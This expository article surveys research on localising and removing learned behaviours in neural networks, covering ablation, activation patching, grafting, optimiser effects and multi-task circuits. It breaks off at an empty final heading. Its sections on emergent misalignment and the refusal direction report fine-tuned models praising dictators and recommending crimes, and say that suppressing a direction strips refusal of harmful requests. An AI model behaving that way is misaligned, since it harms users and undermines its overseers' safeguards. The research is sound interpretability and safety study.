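# How multi-task training affects where neural networks store learned behaviours and how easily those behaviours can be removed

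## What does it mean to locate a behaviour in a network, and to remove it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. A behaviour is a regular way in which a trained network responds to a certain kind of input. For example, a language model might refuse requests for dangerous instructions, translate French into English, or write faulty code whenever a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Developers sometimes want to remove a behaviour because it is dangerous, reveals private information or is otherwise unwanted, without training a new network from scratch. How hard this is depends on which parts of the network produce the behaviour and what else uses those parts. Both may differ depending on whether the network learned only that behaviour or learned it in multi-task training, in which a network learns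 several tasks, either mixed throughout or in changing proportions.

### Parameters, activations and training

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. The activations at one point in the network form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

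Most current language models are transformers. For each word or word fragment in a text, a transformer maintains a vector that researchers call the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons, work on one position at a time and often transform information or retrieve facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the outcome as a running sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream h after layer ℓ is

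h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) stands for the input text and the remaining terms are the contributions of the attention heads and MLPs so far. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one of them away and observe what changes in the output.

Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, which runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates how much a slight change in each parameter θ would change the loss, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ, where η sets the size of the step. A parameter that makes no difference to the loss on the current examples has a derivative of zero, so this rule leaves it unchanged. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) use this property in *Entangled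 Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. On some training examples, they set a small group of parameters to zero while the network computes its output, and that group then receives no gradient. Many training recipes also include weight decay, however, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, even those with a derivative of zero.

### Circuits, directions and superposition

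Researchers describe the location of a behaviour in two main ways. The first is as a circuit, a set of connected components, such as attention heads, neurons or whole layers, that together carry out the behaviour. In a much-studied example, a competent language model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task includes "name mover" heads, which are among the key components that produce the right answer.

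A direction is a vector in activation space whose presence or strength correlates with a behaviour. The dot product φ·h measures how strongly a direction φ is present in an activation vector h, and adding or subtracting multiples of φ can change the behaviour. In the standard example, researchers found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may not be the only structure that carries refusal. It is also an open question how far directions suffice in general. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) find good evidence that networks represent some concepts as directions, but also counterexamples in some models to the claim that they represent all concepts this way.

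A single neuron often responds to more than one kind of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks, including one that represented five features in two dimensions, each as a direction in a plane. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another. If they are spread evenly round a circle, each is 72 degrees from its neighbours, and activating one feature produces a false partial signal for the others. Superposition is still useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are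 active on any given input, because most of the possible interference then doesn't occur.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that a neuron can come to represent several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, so finding such a neuron does not prove that the network has too few. In either case, switching off a neuron to remove one behaviour may also partly disable several unrelated ones.

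### Finding the parts that a behaviour depends on

The oldest test is ablation, which means switching off a component and seeing what stops working. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) took a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and silenced the 20 neurons of its first hidden layer one at a time. Silencing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and ruined the recognition of 1, 4, 7 and 9. Silencing another lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1, and silencing a third lowered it by 1.4 points. Single ablations did not show that some neurons could compensate for each other. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the images of one digit after losing either neuron, but misread those same images after losing both.

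Setting an activation to zero is a crude intervention, since zero may be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average value over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled. Their main recommendation is a more controlled technique, activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with activations from another. To find where a model handles the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, a researcher

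1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one;
3. measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for every component of interest.

Both prompts are English statements about the location of a landmark, so components that handle only those shared properties drop out of the comparison.

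Patching can run in either direction, and each direction tests something different. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Inserting normal activations into an altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component alone is enough, each looks sufficient but neither looks necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers contain such backups. When a researcher ablates a name mover head, another head that was previously inactive replaces part of its contribution. In one experiment they cite, this compensation made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so a simple ablation can make an important component look minor.

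A third method uses training to find the weights a task depends on, instead of testing components one by one. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network, attached an on-off switch to every weight (a parameter that scales a connection), and trained only the switches. Training rewarded good performance on one chosen task and penalised every weight left on. The weights that remain form a mask, a candidate for the subnetwork behind the task. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and keeps the rest, which tests whether the behaviour can be removed. In a network that added two separate pairs of numbers, deleting the weights found for the first pair left accuracy at 2% on that pair and 100% on the other. A related technique, grafting, copies a small set of trained parameters into an earlier version of the network to check whether it gains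 the skill.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) set a stricter standard for masks over attention heads and neurons. The selected components had to be necessary for answering a question about one fact in one format, sufficient to restore the answer when the prompt no longer named the subject, and specific, meaning that other facts and formats stayed intact. For facts about countries' official languages in a model with 7 billion parameters, removing the selected components cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, while everything else changed by at most 8%. The low end of the target range shows that a highly specific mask can still leave much of the behaviour in place.

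The results of all these methods depend on their settings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of altering the prompt and scoring the result could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any ablation of a circuit, including the type of component, the replacement value and the positions in the text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) casts doubt on whether the subnetworks found in earlier work with learned masks reflect the network's real mechanism, partly because those methods use the learned mask itself as the ablation. A search over millions of possible masks may well find one that scores well without capturing that mechanism.

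Finding a component is also different from knowing where to intervene. Many studies confirm a location by editing it and checking that the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that this check is incomplete, because a successful edit does not show that the edited location was necessary or that editing elsewhere would have worked less well.

### Localisation and entanglement

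Localisation is the degree to which a behaviour depends on a small, identifiable part of the network. Entanglement is the degree to which two behaviours depend on the same parameters, components or directions. A behaviour can be well localised and still be hard to remove cleanly, as a small calculation shows.

Let a behaviour use a single direction b and let a task worth keeping use a single direction k, both of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is c, which equals the dot product b·k. The usual way to erase a direction, set out in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) for the case of gender information in word representations, is projection: subtract from every activation vector x whatever part of it lies along b, so that x becomes x − (b·x)b. Applied to the kept task's direction, this gives

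k − cb, with squared length 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c².

The behaviour is perfectly localised at both c = 0.1 and c = 0.7, since it occupies exactly one direction and projection removes all of it. But the kept task loses 1% of its signal, measured as squared length, at c = 0.1 and 49% at c = 0.7. The loss also depends on overlap for the five evenly spread features in two dimensions, where projecting out one feature removes 10% of the squared length of its two neighbours and 65% of that of the other two.

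Losing half the signal need not halve a task's accuracy, since a task with a comfortable margin may lose very little. Orthogonal projection is also only one way to remove a direction. *LEACE* (2023) shows that it is generally not the erasure that disturbs the data least, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) derives an edit that sets one concept's score to zero while holding the scores of the other listed concepts fixed. In the two-direction example, such an edit preserves all of the kept task's signal but has to move the vector further. The squared size of the smallest such change is c²/(1 − c²), which is 0.01 at c = 0.1 and 0.96 at c = 0.7, and grows without limit as the two directions approach each other. A larger change is more likely to disturb unlisted features. A better method can therefore reduce the damage from entanglement,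 but it cannot separate two behaviours that use the same direction.

Evidence from trained language models supports the same conclusion. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, separating knowledge of biology from other knowledge to different degrees, and then tried to remove the biology. For the same amount of forgetting, under two of three removal methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on the text to be kept as the most entangled model did. Under the third method, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped. They acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement.

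Two tasks can also overlap unequally, with one sharing a larger fraction of its weights than the other. Csordás and colleagues therefore use two measures of overlap. The first is the number of shared weights divided by the number that at least one of the tasks needs, and the second divides by the size of the smaller set instead. If one task needs 10 weights, all of them among the 100 that another task needs, the first measure is 0.1 and the second is 1. Deleting all 100 weights leaves the network unable to do either task. If only the 10 are deleted, the other task loses a tenth of its weights, and only testing can show how much that affects it.

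### Four tests of removability

"Easy to remove" can mean several things, and a network may do well on one and badly on another.

A behaviour survives random damage if it persists when neurons or weights fail regardless of their function. Suppose each neuron has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. A behaviour that depends on one neuron survives 90% of the time. A behaviour that needs all ten of its neurons survives about 35% of the time, while one that needs any one of its ten neurons fails once in ten billion times.

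In a deliberate cut, someone who knows or can discover where the behaviour is tries to stop it. The cut succeeds if the behaviour stops. Ablating a single neuron is enough to stop the one-neuron behaviour, which usually survived random damage, and also the behaviour that needs all ten neurons. The redundant behaviour requires ten separate cuts. Cuts can be made by ablation, by projection, or by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest.

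Collateral damage is the harm that removing a behaviour does to a network's other abilities. Measuring it properly requires more than one comparison. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tracks the target, closely related material and general text separately. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and text from books, four unlearning methods appeared selective until the evaluation included general encyclopaedia text, where the model's results shifted by 15% to 27%.

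Return is the reappearance of the behaviour after further training. A behaviour that no longer shows but comes back with little training or a small intervention is dormant. Projection can leave a behaviour dormant when it is applied only to activations, because it blocks a direction but leaves the parameters that produce it in place. Networks can regain lost performance quickly. When Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters (small pattern detectors) from one important layer of an image classifier, a single pass through the training data brought accuracy back to within one percentage point of its original level. Accuracy still recovered to within four points after repeated rounds that removed about 80% of the layer's filters. But these networks retrained on the full original data, so they may have learned some of the lost ability from scratch. Showing that a behaviour was dormant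 would require comparing how quickly it returns with how quickly a network that never had it learns it.

Later removals can also partly undo an earlier one. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a model with half a billion parameters and then erased two unrelated concepts. The later edits raised the model's probability for the first fact from about 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 130 (a drop in negative log-probability from 8.91 to 4.85), still far below the roughly 95% before any edit. The fact had not become usable again, but because of this partial recovery the paper recommends repeating the check after every subsequent edit.

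## Where does a behaviour sit when it is trained on its own?

Most developers who want a large network to learn one behaviour start with a pretrained network, which has already learned from a large and varied body of data. They then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset that shows the behaviour. Researchers can compare the network before and after fine-tuning. Whatever fine-tuning added must lie in the difference, but that difference can involve almost every parameter, and much of it may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

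### Grafting a skill onto the pretrained network

Grafting tests how little of the difference is enough. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, applied it to RoBERTa-base, an early language model with roughly 100 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model on 13 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, with a separate copy for each task. For each copy, they then

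1. ranked the parameters by how far fine-tuning had moved them, and took the top 0.001% as a first guess;
2. gave every parameter a switch between its pretrained and its fine-tuned value, set at first according to that guess;
3. trained only the switches, for 100 steps, to reduce errors on the task;
4. built a network from the resulting mask and tested it without further training.

The grafted network's parameters are

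θ(grafted) = γ ⊙ θ(fine-tuned) + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ(pretrained),

where the mask γ has a 1 or a 0 for each parameter and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If fine-tuning moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53, the grafted network uses 0.53 where the mask is 1 and 0.50 where it is 0. The masks of Csordás and colleagues set unselected weights to zero, whereas grafting returns them to their pretrained values, so the network keeps what it knew before.

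When the training set was large, about 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500, were enough to recover over 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. With a small training set, three tasks reached only 93% to 94%. Grafting the parameters that had changed most worked much worse than grafting those the trained switches selected, so the size of a parameter's change is a poor guide to its importance.

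The 95% figure compares whole scores, so it is higher than the share of fine-tuning's gain that the graft recovered. On a two-choice task about questions and text passages, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted one 84.7%, a ratio of 96%. Guessing would score about 50%. If the pretrained model did no better than that, the graft recovered 34.7 of the 38 points gained, or 91%.

Grafted models were better calibrated than the fine-tuned models, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On single-sentence tasks, the average calibration error fell from 7.5% to 2.5%, while accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point. Some of the changes fine-tuning made to the other 99.99% of the parameters apparently made the model overconfident without making it much more accurate.

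A successful graft shows that a region is sufficient for the behaviour, but another region might also be sufficient, just as backup heads can replace name movers. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour therefore needs the opposite test, which resets the region to its pretrained values and leaves the rest of the network fine-tuned.

The same skill can also end up in different places depending on which parameters training is allowed to change. Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafting with a method that trains only a network's biases, the constants added to its weighted sums, which make up about 0.1% of the parameters. This method nearly matched full fine-tuning, scoring 87.8% on the two-answer task. But when they grafted only the biases from a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, the graft performed poorly, so ordinary fine-tuning does not put the skill in the biases even though they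 can hold it.

### How the optimiser spreads a behaviour out

The main grafting results came from models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the plain update rule given earlier. Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW on single tasks, they could no longer find a tiny region that performed well.

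AdamW's rule, leaving out weight decay and some corrections, is

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v largely cancels the size of the gradient. As *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) points out, the first step after a reset moves every parameter by about the same distance, however small its gradient.

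The optimiser can change how localised a behaviour is. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 100 and 10,000 others have gradients of 0.1. For a small step, each parameter lowers the loss by roughly its gradient times the distance it moves. Under SGD, that distance is proportional to the gradient, so the first parameter contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the others together contribute 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100. A graft of the first parameter alone captures 99% of the improvement. If AdamW moves every parameter by one unit, the contributions are 100 and 1,000, and the same graft captures only 9%.

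Panigrahi and colleagues restored localisation under AdamW by adding an ℓ1 penalty, which charges the network for the total distance its parameters move:

L(total) = L(task) + 0.001 × Σ |θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pretrained)|.

The penalty pulls each parameter back towards its pretrained value with the same force however far it has moved. A parameter that barely helps the task therefore stays close to that value, while one that helps a lot can still move. This means that where a behaviour sits depends on how developers train it as well as on the behaviour itself. The number of tasks may matter too, because models trained with AdamW on several tasks together had localised regions even without the penalty.

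More recent work has found that the optimiser has a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. AdamW changed about 10% of the parameters and SGD about 0.01%, although the two models had almost the same average score on six benchmarks (69.5 and 70.0). An optimiser that kept AdamW's adjustable step sizes but dropped its averaging of past gradients also changed many parameters, while SGD with such averaging changed few. This suggests that the adjustable step sizes are a cause.

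Some of the parameters counted as unchanged in these percentages did have gradients, but computers store parameters with limited precision, and the updates were so small that rounding erased them. The parameters that did change were scattered across all the layers, so a behaviour can involve very few parameters without sitting in one part of the network.

### Traces in the activations

Fine-tuning also changes a network's activations, sometimes on inputs unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model, and the version of it from before fine-tuning, on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions. When they translated these average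 differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words concerned the subject of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had given the models' activations a constant shift towards that subject, regardless of the input.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a network can lower its loss by always favouring cakes. To test this, they fine-tuned three of the base models and replaced the part of the activations that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their own training data, but two of the three did better on unrelated text, as expected if the shift was a side effect of narrow data.

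Mixing unrelated text into the training data noticeably weakened the trace, even at one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples. With two unrelated texts per example, one of the two measures came close to its baseline in all three models. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model. Broad training on conversations left little or no trace. Experiments on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore make behaviours learned alongside many others seem easier to find than they are.

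### One direction for many kinds of misalignment

Training a model on narrow data can change its behaviour broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

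Researchers later looked for a direction associated with misalignment in the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Then, at each of its 48 layers, they subtracted its average activations on acceptable answers from its average activations on misaligned ones, which gave one direction per layer. Adding a direction from a middle layer to the original model's activations made up to half of its answers misaligned.

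Removing the directions reduced misalignment. In one fine-tuned medical model, 11.25% of answers were misaligned. Projecting out each layer's own direction cut this to 0%, and projecting out a single direction from every layer cut it to 1%. A direction from this model also reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a second model, which had been trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. The two models had learned from different data, and the second had far more trainable parameters, so the result suggests that their misalignment depends on similar directions.

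Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, likewise report cosine similarities above 0.8 between directions from different misaligned models. They also offer reasons why training tends to produce broad misalignment instead of misalignment confined to the subject of the data.

However, similar effects do not always come from similar vectors. Researchers can produce emergent misalignment by training a single low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to a network whose original weights stay frozen. The simplest kind adds varying amounts of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-14B, the cosine between such a vector and the misalignment direction from the same layer was only 0.04. Projecting that direction out of the adapter's vector removes only 0.16% of the vector's squared length, but it reduced misalignment by 30%. Projecting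 the same direction out of the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. A small overlap can evidently have a large effect on behaviour, and part of the adapter's effect reaches the misalignment direction only after further processing.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a refusal direction in each of the chat models it examined. Suppressing it made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. But developers usually teach refusal as part of broad training in conversation, so a behaviour's dependence on one direction is not evidence that it was trained on its own.

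*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later results that complicate this finding. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, including declining harmful requests, asking for missing information and admitting that the model lacks an ability. The directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. At a cosine of 0.5, projecting out one direction leaves 75% of the other's squared length. Consistent with this, refusal rates for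 incomplete or unsupported requests were still roughly 30% to 50% after the direction for safety refusals was suppressed.

When Joad and colleagues strengthened the directions instead, each direction increased refusals in much the same way, including refusals of harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Analysis of the models' features suggests this is because the categories share a common core of features and each adds some of its own. A test that only strengthens a direction could therefore make refusal look simpler than it is.

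### Does fine-tuning build new machinery?

A small change to a network can have a large effect if it activates a mechanism the network learned in pretraining. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this on entity tracking, the ability to read that the apple is in Box C and later say what Box C contains. In the pretrained model Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that accounted for all of the model's 66% accuracy. They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

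| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with the same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, training all parameters | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit recovered 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored about 0%. In the arithmetic models, it outperformed the whole pretrained model, but it did not explain the full improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original circuit's heads.

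Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found much the same in GPT-2 small when they trained it on the "John and Mary" task. Existing heads performed their functions more strongly, and additional heads began to perform the same functions. One backup head that had contributed little became a regular name mover. Fine-tuning here strengthened the behaviour and spread it over more components, which could make it harder to remove by ablating the original heads.

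Results were different when the pretrained model was bad at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks on which models began with low accuracy. On three of these tasks, the connections in the circuits changed at two to three times the rate of the components, and they concluded that fine-tuning had formed new circuits. This need not contradict the earlier results. Llama-7B could already track entities far better than chance, so training had an existing mechanism to strengthen. The studies also measured different things, and a network can keep the same heads while changing how they connect.

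Nadaf looked for the mechanism behind emergent misalignment in the original Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, so differences in the activations came from the descriptions. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in strongly overlapping subspaces (small sets of directions).

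Projecting this subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning used something already present in the original model, though they come from one model and a single-author preprint. The projection also eliminated the narrow bad advice taught by the training data. Nadaf measured the narrow and broad behaviours with the same alignment ratings, so the experiment does not establish whether the two can be separated.

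Projecting out the same subspace was much less effective once the model had already learned to be misaligned. When Nadaf tried this, misaligned answers fell by only 36%. The earlier experiments on Qwen2.5-14B removed nearly all misaligned answers after training, but they used directions taken from a misaligned model's own answers. Fine-tuning may have created other ways of producing misaligned answers that a search of the original model would miss, although the experiments also used different questions and judges. Nadaf also tried to edit the subspace out of the weights after training, but these attempts failed. In one, the edit subtracted only 0.3% of the total weight change.

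If fine-tuning mainly connects a behaviour to existing mechanisms, a small edit might break the connection but leave the mechanisms in place for later training to use. Chhabra and colleagues saw something like this when they trained GPT-2 small on sentences that ended with the wrong name. The name mover heads lost their ability to copy the correct name, and most of the damage was in the original circuit. The original mechanism returned after a few passes through correct examples.

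## Do tasks learned together share parts of the network or divide it?

Fine-tuning on one task tends to build on what the network learned in pretraining. When a network learns several tasks in the same training run, the tasks may all use the same parts of the network (a shared representation), or each may use parts that the others do not (a partitioned representation). Researchers have found both, sometimes in a single network. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they measured different things. For example, two tasks can change different parameters inside one attention head, or use the same neurons but produce different patterns of activity in them.

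### Eight tasks in one language model

Some of the clearest evidence for division comes from Panigrahi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a single RoBERTa-base model on eight datasets at once. The datasets involved judging sentiment, classifying texts, recognising paraphrases, and deciding whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference). The model was about as accurate on each task as a model trained on that task alone, so the tasks did not noticeably interfere with one another.

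They then used grafting to learn a separate mask for each task. For tasks i and j with regions γ(i) and γ(j), they measured

overlap(i, j) = |γ(i) ∩ γ(j)| / |γ(j)|,

which is the fraction of task j's parameters that also belong to task i's region. The overlaps were very small. They were slightly larger for similar tasks, such as two sets of reviews with sentiment labels or two datasets for natural language inference.

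Regions this small would overlap very little by chance. Two sets of 5,000 parameters picked at random from 100 million would share an average of 0.25 parameters (5,000 × 5,000 / 100,000,000). The low overlap between unrelated tasks therefore shows only that training did not draw them to the same parameters. The larger overlap between similar tasks is harder to explain by chance.

Panigrahi and colleagues also tested what each region does. They grafted one task's region onto the pretrained network and measured how much of the multi-task model's improvement it recovered on every task:

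relative gain = (grafted accuracy − pretrained accuracy) / (multi-task accuracy − pretrained accuracy).

A region helped with its own task and a few similar ones, though the help was not always mutual. The region for MRPC, a set of paraphrased sentences, helped with QQP, a set of paraphrased questions, but the region for QQP did not help with MRPC. The region for a task about matching questions to passages also helped with QQP, presumably because both datasets contain questions. Tasks can apparently be similar in the form of their text as well as in the skill they are meant to test.

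Combining the regions of several tasks recovered about 70% of the improvement on those tasks and related ones, but not on others. Adjusting the combined region for ten training steps raised this to about 80%. Since adjustment helped, the regions may interact to some extent.

Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on many tasks encourages a network to localise each one, which would explain the localised regions they found after multi-task training with AdamW. But their masks cover only the changes made by fine-tuning. Every grafted model still uses nearly all of the pretrained network, so two tasks whose regions don't overlap may depend on the same pretrained circuits.

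### One circuit for two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that two tasks share many components of GPT-2 Medium, a model pretrained on general text. One is the "John and Mary" task. In the other, the prompt mentions three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

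They traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces one component's output and lets only chosen later components respond. This shows which route an effect takes through the network. The two circuits had similar steps:

| Step | Names task | Colours task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads detect that a name occurs twice | Heads detect that an object occurs twice |
| 2 | "Inhibition" heads send a signal to ignore the repeated name | "Content gatherer" heads send information about which object the question concerns |
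| 3 | Mover heads copy the remaining name | Mover heads copy the object's colour |

Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both. The names circuit also used three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the probability of the word it attends to. The colours circuit used three content gatherers instead.

GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, but always answered with one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active during this task, but they did not single out the wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

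Some of this gain is unsurprising because the researchers supplied information about which colours were wrong. Redirecting only the negative mover, which acts directly on the answer, raised accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads is a more informative test because they work mainly through other heads. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. This is good evidence that the two tasks can use the same mechanism as well as the same heads.

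Some circuits overlap much less. Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 Small, a known circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads or steps with the names circuit. Sharing therefore seems to depend on whether tasks need the same steps, and tasks that look different can still have steps in common.

Tasks may also overlap only in how the network produces its answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected using symbolic prompts also had effects on prompts in ordinary language. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the experiment could not separate shared reasoning from shared handling of the answer. The paper warns against assuming either reuse or no reuse in a new setting. In GPT-2 Medium, the names and colours tasks both end by copying a word from the prompt, which could explain why they share mover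 heads but not why they also share heads that detect repetition.

Tasks can share attention heads even though their regions in RoBERTa are nearly separate. One attention head in RoBERTa-base has almost 200,000 weights, enough for dozens of non-overlapping regions of 5,000 parameters. Two tasks could therefore have completely separate regions and still both fail when a researcher ablates one head.

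### Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Neuroscientists have studied the same question in recurrent networks, which can hold information over time because their activity at one moment feeds back into the next. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single networks on 20 tasks together, involving working memory, decision-making, categorisation and the suppression of responses. After training, the units had formed clusters that specialised in particular cognitive processes. This divides the network by process and lets tasks that need the same process share a cluster. The networks could also perform some tasks when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks.

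Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, described the shared parts as patterns of activity over time, which they call dynamical motifs, instead of groups of units. One kind of motif is an attractor, a state towards which the network's activity settles. A ring attractor is a circle of such states, each of which can stand for a different direction. Tasks that require the network to remember a direction can all use the same ring.

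The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes the 15 tasks used in this line of research. On each trial, the network receives four noisy sensory inputs, a "fixation" input and a signal that identifies the task. It has to turn the sensory inputs into three outputs according to that task's rule. The inputs change abruptly between phases of the trial, for instance when a stimulus disappears and the network has to remember it.

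The same group of units can support more than one computation, with an input determining which one occurs. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) examined a network trained on all 15 tasks and varied the fixation input during a memory task. Activity collapsed to a single resting state when the input was 0, but settled into a ring of states that preserved the stimulus when the input was near 1.

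Similar activity is not enough to prove that two tasks use the same connections. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) makes this point with two small recurrent networks that produce identical activity but respond differently to a disturbance. A simple version has two units:

x(next) = 0.9x + r·y
y(next) = 0.5y

If y starts at zero, it stays there, and x shrinks by 10% at each step whatever the value of r. The connection from y to x has no visible effect until someone disturbs y. Interventions such as ablation therefore give better evidence of sharing than similarities between recordings of activity.

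The paper applied this kind of test to a 256-unit network trained on the same 15 tasks. It calculated how a small disturbance at one point would affect later activity in each task, then compared the patterns across tasks. In tasks that called for an immediate reaction, the disturbance had comparatively local effects, while memory tasks developed pathways that spanned the delay. This supports the idea that the network is divided by type of computation.

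### When two tasks need opposite things

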